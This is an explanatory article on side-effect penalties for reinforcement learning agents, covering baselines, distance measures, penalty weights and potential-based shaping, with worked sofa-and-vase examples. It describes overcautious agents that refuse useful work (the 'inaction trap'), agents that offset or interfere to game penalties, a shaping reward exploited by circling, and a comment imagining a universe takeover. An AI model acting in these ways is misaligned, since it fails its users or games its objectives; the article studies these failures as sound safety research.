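# State-distance measures in side-effect penalties, and the overcaution they cause in reinforcement learning agents

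## Penalties for side effects and the distance inside them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A side-effect penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts from this reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways its task does not require. The size of the penalty depends on the designer's choice of state-distance measure, a rule that gives a number for how far one state of the world is from another.

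A robot must carry a box across a room where a sofa stands half in the way and a vase sits on the floor a little further along. It is trained with a reward only for delivering the box, so it will push the sofa aside and, if that saves a step, break the vase. People would mind the broken vase but not the moved sofa. Yet moving the sofa is the bigger change by many simple measures, such as the number of pixels that change in a camera image. A penalty based on such a measure makes the robot careful about the sofa and fairly careless about the vase. Overcaution means avoiding changes that nobody minds when doing so makes the robot worse at its task.

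In reinforcement learning, a *state* is a full description of the agent's world at one moment, including where the robot, the box, the sofa and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an *action* and the world moves to its next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *reward* is a number the agent receives at every step. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward after discounting. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 ten steps away counts as about 17. Work on side effects usually adds an action called the *no-op*, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for a step.

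### Why a list of forbidden changes runs out

A designer who foresees that the robot might break the vase can add a negative reward for breaking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) grants that this works, but points out that the same robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. If the reward omits such damage, it gives it zero weight, and the agent will then accept a large disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

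*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. The paper gives three reasons why designers miss such cases beforehand: side effects are hard to foresee, systems are used in different settings from those they were tested in, and users differ in what they mind. The paper deals with negative side effects, but the 'side effects' of an agent's actions include any change that the task did not require, even one that people would welcome or never notice.

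Logicians working on artificial intelligence met this difficulty in the 1960s as the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, classical logic yields the conclusion that it is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Stating what each action leaves unchanged takes almost M × N "frame axioms" for M actions and N properties, so 20 actions and 100 properties need nearly 2,000. Logicians avoided this by assuming that a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary, and according to the encyclopedia the technical problem is more or less solved.

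Reward designers, like logicians, have too many things to specify, though they must specify values instead of facts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward a designer intends into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write, but designers get the environment part wrong because it has to cover everything that could happen besides the task. Logicians assume by default that things stay as they are, and a side-effect penalty makes this an instruction to leave things as they are unless the benefit to the task outweighs the penalty. This assumes that people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to hurt than help. The assumption seems reasonable in a living room, but much less so in a burning building.

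A designer who knows the harm can still penalise it directly, though this also has a drawback. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a test on language-model agents that grant favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on the damaging favours cut the rate of harm among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, even though the penalty covered only a harm the researchers had picked out by hand.

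### Penalising change in general

Amodei and colleagues proposed penalising "change to the environment" itself, or giving the agent a budget for it, partly because side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture, so one good penalty might work for both.

The simplest version in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) penalizes the distance between the present state and the initial state. The agent would then also resist change from every other source, including nature and other people. If the owner of the room came home and moved the sofa to the window, the robot would have a reason to push it back. The paper suggests a better comparison, with the state that would have resulted from a very passive policy, such as standing still. But it questions this too, since a robot that suddenly stops acting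 while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. The paper reports no experiments on these ideas, but it sketches one for others to run, in a toy room with randomly placed obstacles.

Later researchers wrote the proposal as a formula. At time step t the agent receives

R(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here R is the designer's specified reward, sₜ is the present state, and bₜ is the *baseline*, the state the formula compares with sₜ. The distance between the two states is d, which some papers call the deviation measure. The penalty weight λ (β in some papers) converts distance into reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a designer can choose the baseline and the distance independently. Lindner and colleagues find that most proposals in the literature fit this form.

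Suppose the agent earns 50 for delivering the box, loses 1 for each step, and needs two extra steps to walk round the vase. If it is penalised once for breaking the vase, any penalty λ · d above 2 makes the detour the better route. Krakovna and colleagues compare this with an agent that must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the omelette earns 50 and broken eggs count the same as a broken vase, the agent still breaks them as long as λ · d stays below 50. A hard rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette at any reward. The distance contributes nothing to this result, because it is the same for the eggs and the vase. The agent spares the vase but breaks the eggs only because the omelette puts more reward at stake and λ happens to place the penalty between 2 and 50. Choosing such a λ is a separate problem.

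### Three baselines

Researchers have mostly used three baselines. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced one of them, stepwise inaction. They interpreted each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order.

| Baseline | Comparison state at step t | Assumption about good order |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at step 0 | The world was in good order when the agent started |
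| Inaction | The state that would exist had the agent done nothing since step 0 | Processes already under way at the start lead to good order |
| Stepwise inaction | The state that would exist had the agent done nothing in its last step only | People and processes keep restoring good order in response to the agent |

With the starting-state baseline, even the moving hands of a clock add to the penalty, as Turner and colleagues remark. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world where this causes harm. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish one square to the right after every action of the agent, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square on the way. Eating the sushi is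 irreversible, and the agent is penalized for the loss. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt, it avoids that part of the penalty, but the customer goes hungry. Stopping changes that others or nature would have made, in order to keep the world near the baseline, is called *interference*.

The researchers scored behaviour from 0 (interference) to 1 (the best behaviour). An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. They also tested two of the field's more refined distances: relative reachability, which averages the loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state, and attainable utility, which is based on how well the agent could do on other goals. With the starting-state baseline, both scored 0. When the researchers switched to the inaction baseline and kept the same distances, both scored close to 1, so the baseline was at fault. The researchers tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300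 and kept the best, so a poor choice of λ does not explain the zeros. Both routes earn the same reward in the same time, so in principle any λ above zero is enough to decide between them.

In that experiment, a cruder distance, which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline, produced no interference even with the starting state as the baseline. This result could be misleading, because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

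The inaction baseline prevents interference because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate with a vase on the conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would soon have broken, so from then on an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every step until the episode ends. If the agent rescues the vase at step 3 of a 20-step episode and the penalty is one point per step, it loses about 17 points by leaving the vase intact. It can avoid most of that penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. This is *offsetting*: undoing the results of one's own work after collecting the reward, in order to return to the baseline. Agents with several of the distances did this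 and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

Some versions of the penalty avoided this problem. If a distance penalizes only changes that the agent can never reverse, lifting a vase off a belt is not penalized, so there is nothing to offset. A distance can therefore hide a flaw in the baseline, and passing one test is weak evidence that both the distance and the baseline are sound.

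The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the agent for each change only once, at the same step at which it earns the reward for that change, and doesn't penalize it for doing nothing afterwards. Every distance that Krakovna and colleagues tried passed the vase test with this baseline. However, the baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it breaks, it also breaks in the comparison state, which now branches off after the agent's action. The fix is to simulate the future from both states, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare the two runs. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at all later steps with a discount. This requires a model of the world, and the grid-world agents had a perfect one for predicting the effects of a no-op. Lindner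 and colleagues also object that an agent simulated in this way can never follow up on an action. For example, an agent that jumps can't then act to land.

Lindner and colleagues also discuss an example from later work by Krakovna's group. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under stepwise inaction with simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door does not reduce that penalty, so the agent has no incentive from the penalty to close it, even though people would want it to. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between the goal of a task, such as rescuing a vase, which the agent should not undo, and a means to the goal, such as opening the door, which it should. They regard finding a baseline that makes this distinction as an unsolved problem.

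Doing nothing is sometimes the worst thing an agent can do. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, a no-op at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if a no-op would make the box-carrying robot drop the box onto the vase, the robot receives no penalty for breaking the vase with its elbow.

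### Which rules the distance should obey

Mathematicians call a distance a *metric* if it satisfies three conditions for all states x, y and z:

- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same state
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y never makes the journey shorter

Symmetry is the condition that fits side effects worst, because a robot can turn a vase into shards with one bump but cannot turn the shards back into a vase. A *quasimetric* is a distance that may differ by direction but keeps the other two conditions. Travel time is an example, and *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the expected minimum time from one state to another as a quasimetric. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) shows that the lowest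 possible cost of getting from one state to another is always a quasimetric. The best route from x to z is the best of all routes, including those through y, so it cannot cost more than the best route through y. This is guaranteed only for the best policy, and the costs under a worse policy may violate it.

A side-effect penalty is usually more useful if it measures the distance from the present state back to the baseline, rather than the reverse. This distance is very large when the agent has broken a vase, which is hard to restore, and small when it has saved a vase that would otherwise have broken, since breaking it is easy. However, the theorem does not show that people care about the effort needed to return to the baseline. A robot may need an hour to push a heavy sofa back into place even though nobody minds where the sofa stands.

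The condition on zero distance is also worth loosening. *NFTR* (2026), a recent paper on goal-reaching agents, requires a positive distance between any two different states, whereas Wang and colleagues require only that a state be at distance zero from itself. The looser condition lets a designer assign distance zero to two states that differ only in that a sofa has moved thirty centimetres. This is risky, because damage that shows up only in the ignored details then goes unpenalized.

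The triangle inequality, by contrast, looks worth keeping, at least with the stepwise baseline. If the distance were the square of how far the sofa moves, one push of two metres would incur a penalty of 4, but twenty pushes of ten centimetres would incur only 0.2 in total. An agent penalised at each step could then rearrange the whole room with very little penalty by moving things in small steps.

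None of these conditions specifies what a state consists of. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant or a constantly changing environment depending on how the designer represents it and measures the distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a more extreme example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which every particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Turning the refrigerator off changes this property for every particle in the universe, so a distance that counted changed properties, including this one, would rate that as a far larger change than breaking the vase.

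## How a wrong distance makes an agent overcautious

The distance affects an agent's behaviour only by changing which policy has the highest total of reward minus penalty. A mistake in the distance therefore does no damage unless it gives a different policy the highest total. The agent may then refuse a harmless change, cause a harmful one, or do both.

### Four causes of overcaution

An agent is overcautious if the penalty is its only reason for rejecting a policy that would earn more on the task and whose results people would mind no more than those of its own policy. For example, a robot is overcautious if it leaves a box undelivered because it would have to push a sofa, but not if it walks round a vase that the shorter route would break. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) sums up the purpose of low-impact agents as "do nothing else", but an overcautious agent neglects the task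 too.

The baseline, the distance, the penalty weight λ, and the behaviour of the world itself can each cause overcaution, and each cause needs a different fix. Krakovna and colleagues examined the baseline and the distance separately.

Suppose first that the distance is sound but λ is too large. If the moved sofa counts as 10 and a careful delivery is worth 9, a robot with λ = 1 stays where it is, and a robot with λ = 0.5 delivers the box, so lowering λ solves the problem. At the extreme, the agent is trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training with verifiable penalties, reports that task success then fell to zero in every training run, and calls this the "inaction trap".

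A bad baseline can have the same effect. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot may stand in the doorway to keep the owner from coming in and moving the sofa, and so never deliver the box.

The other two causes of overcaution are an environment so sensitive that any action changes everything, and a distance that ranks changes wrongly. Only the last is a fault of the distance itself.

### Worlds in which every act changes everything

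In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. If a robot crosses a garden, it moves some air, and weeks later the weather differs from what it would have been. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, she votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this should still count as low impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close.

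A distance that counts such differences assigns nearly the same large number, D, to every act, and zero to doing nothing. If the most profitable act earns G, the agent compares G − λD with 0. When λD is larger than G, it does nothing. When λD is smaller, it picks the most profitable act, as it would with no penalty, because every other act carries the same penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe both outcomes and call the pull towards doing nothing an "inaction incentive". The article *low impact*, from the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example of the second outcome, in which an agent that disturbs the whole atmosphere whatever it does has no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose.

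How much this matters depends on which actions set off the chaos. Lindner and colleagues call an action *typical* if agents use it for a wide variety of tasks, such as moving around. Firing onboard weapons is *atypical*. The penalty blocks normal work if the world is highly sensitive to typical actions, but if the world is sensitive only to weapons being fired, the penalty mostly blocks firing them, and the agent loses little.

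The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because an agent with a powerful physics engine foresees many more consequences of crossing the garden than one with a crude model of the world. A designer could make the agent worse at prediction, but it would then be less able to foresee that the vase will break. *Low impact* warns that the penalty may work during training, while the agent's model is simple, but stop distinguishing between actions once the agent learns that everything it does affects everything else.

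One response is to describe the world more coarsely. An agent that forecasts online sales doesn't need to model each customer. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the weather still changes even when the description includes only sun and rain. Armstrong and Levinstein favour another response, which is to compare the probabilities of outcomes as the agent could predict them beforehand. Before breakfast, Alice's chance of winning is about the same whichever food the voter gets, so the choice of food has almost no impact. When Lindner and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021, they knew of no method that implemented this.

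*Low impact* raises the objection that an agent might then release a poison as long as it couldn't tell who would be hurt. Whether it would depends on which outcomes the distance includes. The agent can't predict who the victims will be, but it can predict that more people will be hurt, so a distance that includes the number of victims would register the poison.

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that the more refined distances (relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and a later method called future tasks) also fail in chaotic or partly hidden environments. All three compare simulated futures, and errors in the simulation accumulate. Future tasks is affected most because it runs its comparison from the start instead of from the last step. Schimpf and Fluri support these claims with arguments but no experiments.

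Lindner and colleagues say that part of the fix depends on the distance measure, which should distinguish a change in the breeze from a hurricane. But the problem originates in the environment, and a measure that fails to make this distinction might work perfectly well in a closed room.

### The sofa and the vase in numbers

Such a room lets us study a wrong distance on its own. The robot earns 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 if it takes care around the vase. To deliver the box, it must move the sofa whether or not it takes care. Nobody else is in the room and nothing moves by itself, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same. The designer subtracts the penalty once, on the final state, and measures distance by the number of pixels that change in a camera image. Moving the large sofa changes 20,000 pixels, while breaking the vase changes 400.

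| Policy | Reward | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver with care | 9 | 20,000 | 9 − 20,000λ |
| Deliver without care | 10 | 20,400 | 10 − 20,400λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer wants careful delivery to have the highest total. It beats careless delivery when

9 − 20,000λ > 10 − 20,400λ, which means 400λ > 1, or λ > 0.0025.

It beats doing nothing when

9 − 20,000λ > 0, which means λ < 0.00045.

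No λ works, because it would have to be both above 0.0025 and below 0.00045. Careless delivery beats doing nothing when λ is below 10/20,400, or about 0.00049, so the robot breaks the vase below that value and does nothing above it.

At λ = 0.0004, for example, the careful delivery totals 1 and the careless one 1.84. At λ = 0.0005, they total −1 and −0.2, so the robot stays put. The robot would be indifferent between sparing the vase and breaking it only at λ = 0.0025, where both deliveries total −41. The sofa adds so much to the penalty for any delivery that breaking the vase raises that penalty by only 2%, while it raises the reward by 11%.

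If the distance counted the moved sofa as 10 and still counted the vase as 400, careful delivery would total 9 − 10λ and careless delivery 10 − 410λ. Careful delivery would still score higher than careless delivery when λ is above 0.0025, but it would now score higher than doing nothing whenever λ is below 0.9. Any λ between those limits would produce the behaviour people want. The room, the rewards and the baseline are unchanged, so the original failure comes from the distance.

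Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant. An AI system receives a reward in proportion to the plant's production and a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen and others give off poison. Because the distance counts only mass, the system may choose a reaction that releases a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that releases more waste but is harmless. A high λ leaves the plant idle, and lowering it may lead the system to release poison.

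### When some penalty weight works

Let G be the reward for the task and c the cost of taking care. Let n be the distance that the measure assigns to the harmless change the task needs, and h the distance it assigns to the avoidable harm. If the two distances simply add up, as pixel counts do when the objects don't overlap in the image, careful delivery totals G − c − λn and careless delivery totals G − λ(n + h). Careful delivery wins when

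c/h < λ < (G − c)/n.

Such a λ exists only if

n/h < (G − c)/c.

The left side, n/h, is the distance assigned to the harmless change divided by the distance assigned to the harm. The right side is the value of the careful delivery divided by the reward lost by taking care. In the example, the left side is 50 and the right side is 9. A suitable λ would still have existed if the distance had rated the sofa eight times worse than the vase. Multiplying every distance by the same number wouldn't help, because n/h would stay the same.

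Raising the delivery reward helps a little. The reward must be above 51 for any value of λ to work, and at 52 the usable values run from 0.0025 to 0.00255. But a higher reward also gives the robot more reason to deliver when every available route breaks the vase.

The condition becomes stricter when a designer uses one λ for many tasks. λ must be above the largest c/h among all the harms and below the smallest (G − c)/n among all the tasks. If the distance is far too small for one harm and far too large for one harmless change, those two errors can rule out every λ, even if the harm and the change never occur in the same room.

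The thresholds all follow from one rule, which *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) proves for any set of plans. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, first author on "Conservative Agency". If one plan has both a higher reward and a larger distance than another, the agent prefers the higher-reward plan when λ is below the extra reward divided by the extra distance. Breaking the vase earns 1 extra point and adds 400 pixels of distance, so the threshold is 1/400, or 0.0025.

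### When only the careful route moves the sofa

Now suppose the robot can reach its goal past the vase without touching the sofa, and needs to push the sofa aside only to avoid the vase. Careful delivery still totals 9 − 20,000λ, but careless delivery now totals 10 − 400λ. The careless total is higher by 1 + 19,600λ, so raising the penalty weight λ widens the gap. The robot breaks the vase at every λ below 0.025 and does nothing above that.

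The penalty can even cause damage that would not otherwise have happened. If the rewards are changed so that the careful route is quicker and worth 12, against 10 for the careless route, a robot with no penalty moves the sofa and spares the vase. If the designer adds a penalty with λ above 2/19,600, or about 0.0001, the robot becomes overcautious about moving the sofa and breaks the vase instead.

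In general, the careful route now scores higher than the careless one only if λ(h − n) is greater than c. If c is positive, h must therefore be larger than n. When both routes moved the sofa, some λ could still work even if the distance ranked the two changes in the wrong order. Here the distance must rank them correctly, and λ must also be between c/(h − n) and (G − c)/n.

### Searching for a usable λ

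Even when suitable values of the weight λ exist, the designer has to find them. The obvious method is to start with a λ so large that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe because a designer might reduce λ a million times with no effect, then skip the whole safe range in the next step and reach dangerous behaviour.

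For example, when the delivery is worth 52, a designer who starts at λ = 1 and halves it repeatedly goes from about 0.0039, where the robot does nothing, to about 0.00195, where it breaks the vase. This skips the safe range from 0.0025 to 0.00255. Lindner and colleagues point out that any fixed step can miss a safe range in this way, as can other common ways of tuning such numbers. In a simulated room, the designer can go back and try smaller steps. With the very powerful AI systems that concern Armstrong and Levinstein, the designer might not get another chance after overshooting.

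They also have a deeper worry that there may be no safe range to find. If people notice that the AI has acted at all, the news may spread and affect economic policy and the future development of AI. The AI may be able to predict some of this, so any useful act would have a large impact, and the AI could only do nothing or change a great deal. This argument relies on a distance that counts the public's reaction as heavily as direct damage, so it is a stronger objection to that kind of distance than to penalties in general.

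Searching for a good penalty weight also takes a lot of computation. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that each attempt takes a full training run. A weight has no meaning on its own because it converts between quantities with different units, and the effect of adjusting it is hard to predict.

TurnTrout is more hopeful and gives a condition under which a gradual search is safe. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the designer divides the smallest distance of any catastrophic plan by the largest distance of any reasonable plan, then multiplies the result by the difference in reward between the best and worst reasonable plans. If every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the distance of any reasonable plan, and the rewards of reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3, the product is at least 3. Once λ is low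 enough for the agent to choose a reasonable plan, the designer would have to cut λ to a third or less before the agent could choose a catastrophic one.

This margin is relative, so the designer cannot tell from it where to start. TurnTrout suggests starting from a known small unit, such as the impact of making one paperclip. The condition also assumes that the distance already places catastrophes far from reasonable plans. In the pixel example, the careless delivery is only 1.02 times as far away as the careful one, and the designer cannot compensate for such a small difference, however slowly they adjust λ.

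### A limit in place of a penalty

A designer can instead limit the distance and let the agent earn as much reward as it can within that limit. TurnTrout proved that any plan that is best for some λ is also best for some limit, but that some plans are best for a limit and not for any λ. In the sofa and vase example, if both deliveries move the sofa and the limit is 20,000 pixels, the robot is allowed to deliver carefully but not to break the vase as well. It therefore chooses the careful delivery, which no λ could make it do.

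TurnTrout nevertheless prefers the penalty, mainly because it tends to keep preventing catastrophes for longer as the designer relaxes it. A limit doesn't penalize any change that fits within it, so the agent will use all of the allowed impact for a tiny gain. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson argued for a limit because a penalty would allow a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. TurnTrout replied that utility in his setting cannot exceed 1, which answers Hobson's example provided the designer caps the reward. Armstrong and Levinstein also ask for a cap, one low enough that the AI can nearly reach it without much difficulty.

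*Position* adds that a limit has the same units as the quantity it restricts, so a designer can say directly what is wanted. This helps when people understand the quantity, such as the number of accidents, but much less when the quantity is pixels. The limit that saves the vase has to be at least 20,000 and below 20,400, so the designer must know to within 2% how many pixels the sofa will change. If the robot can also get past after pushing the sofa slightly less far, it may change 400 fewer pixels there and then break the vase without exceeding the limit.

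The robot's best policy also depends on whether the limit applies to every run or to the average over many runs, as it does in much of constrained reinforcement learning. With an average limit of 20,000, the robot can do nothing in 2% of runs and deliver carelessly in the other 98%, for an average reward of about 9.8, compared with 9 for taking care every time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the policy the designer wants. The paper's remedy is to let the weights vary while the agent acts and to include them in the state it observes.

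A stricter alternative puts safety first and considers reward only among the safest policies. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares the methods on an agent that must reach a target near an unsafe region. The agent cut through the region to save time under a penalty or a limit above zero, but went all the way round when safety came first or the limit was zero. Going round was possible because a safe path to the target exists. If "safest" meant "fewest changed pixels", the delivery robot would do nothing, since every delivery moves the sofa and so changes pixels.

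Limits can also make an agent overcautious by affecting how it learns. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes tests of constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that trains an agent to keep its expected cost under a limit. As the researchers lowered the limit, the agent failed less often but behaved more conservatively, and at a limit of 0.01 it ended up not moving at all. They attribute this to heavy penalties early in training, after which the agent explored only a narrow range of states. In the sofa example, by contrast, the robot has learned correctly, because doing nothing is the best policy for the reward it was given.

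### Seven cases for testing a distance

An example with one sofa and one vase can't show everything that may go wrong with a distance. The seven changes below test different weaknesses, and the table shows how most people would probably want them ranked.

| Change | Place in the ranking | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's curtains opened | At or near zero | A very visible change that anyone can reverse in seconds |
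| Sofa moved a metre | At or near zero | A large object in a new place, with nothing lost |
| Eggs broken for an ordered omelette | At or near zero | An irreversible change that the task requires |
| One vase broken | Clearly above zero | A small but permanent loss |
| A hundred vases broken | Far above one vase | Whether repeated damage adds up |
| Sofa moved a metre so that it blocks the fire exit | At the top | An ordinary movement with a dangerous result |
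| One digit changed on a medicine label | At the top | A tiny change that may kill someone |

Someone ordered the omelette, but the agent makes the other changes without being asked. It changes a digit in the dose on the label, so 10 milligrams becomes 70, and the sofa stays in front of the exit until somebody notices it.

This ranking is an assumption and does not come from a survey. People might disagree about whether a blocked exit in a house with two other doors is worse than a hundred broken vases, and the ranking does not order the exit and the label. Few would dispute that both are worse than one broken vase, or that one broken vase is worse than opened curtains.

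A distance must get the size of the gaps right as well as the order, because the choice of λ depends on both. If it rated a broken vase at 1.01 and a moved sofa at 1, the order would be correct, but a robot that had to move the sofa for a small reward might still find no acceptable way to do its job. A distance that records only how far the sofa has moved could give the same number for blocking the fire exit as for moving the sofa a metre along an empty wall, and the penalty for the two would then be the same at any λ.

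## What can be proved when the distance is wrong

*All's Well That Ends Well*, a workshop paper by Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), studies *distance-impact penalties*, which are extra rewards computed from a state-distance measure, and how sensitive an agent's behaviour is to the choice of penalty. It proves that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment.

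According to the abstract, the paper also proves necessary and sufficient conditions for a wrongly specified penalty to leave the best policy unchanged, and gives error bounds for cases where it does not. The abstract also reports that the penalties prevented side effects in a range of grid worlds while letting the agents complete their tasks. It gives no scores and does not name the distances, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works with a poor distance.

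The abstract also mentions the proofs but does not include their formulas. The derivations below are independent reconstructions except where a source is cited, and the paper's conditions and bounds may be sharper. The derivations start from potential-based reward shaping, an older theory.

### Extra rewards that cancel

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, but the agent can learn to collect them without completing its task. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a simulated bicycle rider that earned extra reward for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the reward on every lap, and never reached the goal.

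The remedy is to charge the agent for moving away as much as it earns for moving closer. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this extra reward for a step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best. It also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other form guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

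To turn shaping into a side-effect penalty, let the potential be −λ times the distance from the baseline. Writing dₜ for the distance at step t, the extra reward for one step is −λ(γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ). The agent pays when the distance grows and gets a refund when it shrinks. With discounting, the first three extra rewards are:

- −λ(γd₁ − d₀)
- −λ(γ²d₂ − γd₁)
- −λ(γ³d₃ − γ²d₂)

The terms with d₁ and d₂ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. The distance d₀ is zero, because the agent has not changed anything yet. Only −λγ³d₃ is left, and for an episode of T steps the same cancellation leaves

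−λγᵀ · d(final).

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out this sum for any potential.

Suppose a moved sofa counts as 10, λ is 1 and γ is 0.9. The robot pushes the sofa aside, carries the box past, and then either leaves the sofa or pushes it back.

| Step | Extra reward if the sofa stays aside | Extra reward if the robot pushes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Push the sofa aside | −9 | −9 |
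| Carry the box past | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Leave the sofa or push it back | +0.81 | +8.1 |
| Total | −7.29 | 0 |

If a penalty adds the full distance at every step, breaking a vase early in the episode is penalized far more than breaking it near the end. With the penalty used here, the total is the same in both cases if the episodes are equally long. This penalty can also be computed without simulating futures when the baseline is the starting state, which fits the abstract's claim that distance-impact penalties work directly with *model-free* algorithms, which learn from experience without building a model of the world.

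Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a potential-based measure of impact in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. They kept it separate from the task reward instead of combining the two with a fixed λ, and chose actions by rules based on putting one objective ahead of the other. This avoids the search for λ, but the rules interacted badly with noisy estimates of each action's value.

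A penalty on the final state does not cover temporary harm. A robot could leave the sofa across the fire exit until the last step of the episode, then pull it away and receive no penalty, unless someone had been hurt in the meantime and the distance counted the injury.

The choice of baseline still matters. Comparing with the starting state again encourages interference. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of grid worlds for studying side effects, agents under a simple impact penalty destroyed newly formed patterns to bring the grid closer to its initial layout. The inaction baseline removes that incentive, and the sum still cancels, because a potential may depend on the time as well as the state. But an agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt can still gain by offsetting if it puts the vase back early enough for it to break before the episode ends.

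Stepwise inaction works poorly with this scheme. If the extra rewards cancel in the same way, the final distance measures only the effect of the episode's last action. The robot could break the vase, wait one step, and receive no penalty.

### How discounting weakens the penalty

An endless task has no final state. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and if the distance has an upper limit, the whole penalty vanishes. This is the theorem of Ng and colleagues, but they wanted extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, whereas a side-effect penalty is useful only if it changes the best policy when that policy does damage. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that shaping also preserves the gap in value between any policy and the best one, so if breaking the vase was worth one extra point before shaping, it is still worth one extra point afterwards.

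In tasks that end, the leftover final term can change behaviour. Grześ regards this as a fault and gives an example with two end states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. A designer who uses shaping as a side-effect penalty has to skip this step, because it would remove the penalty.

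*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general condition under which shaping is harmless. If the potential depends only on the state and the time, shaping leaves the best policies unchanged if the agent's choice of action does not affect the expected discounted final potential. A distance-impact penalty can therefore change behaviour only where the agent's actions affect the final distance or the length of the episode.

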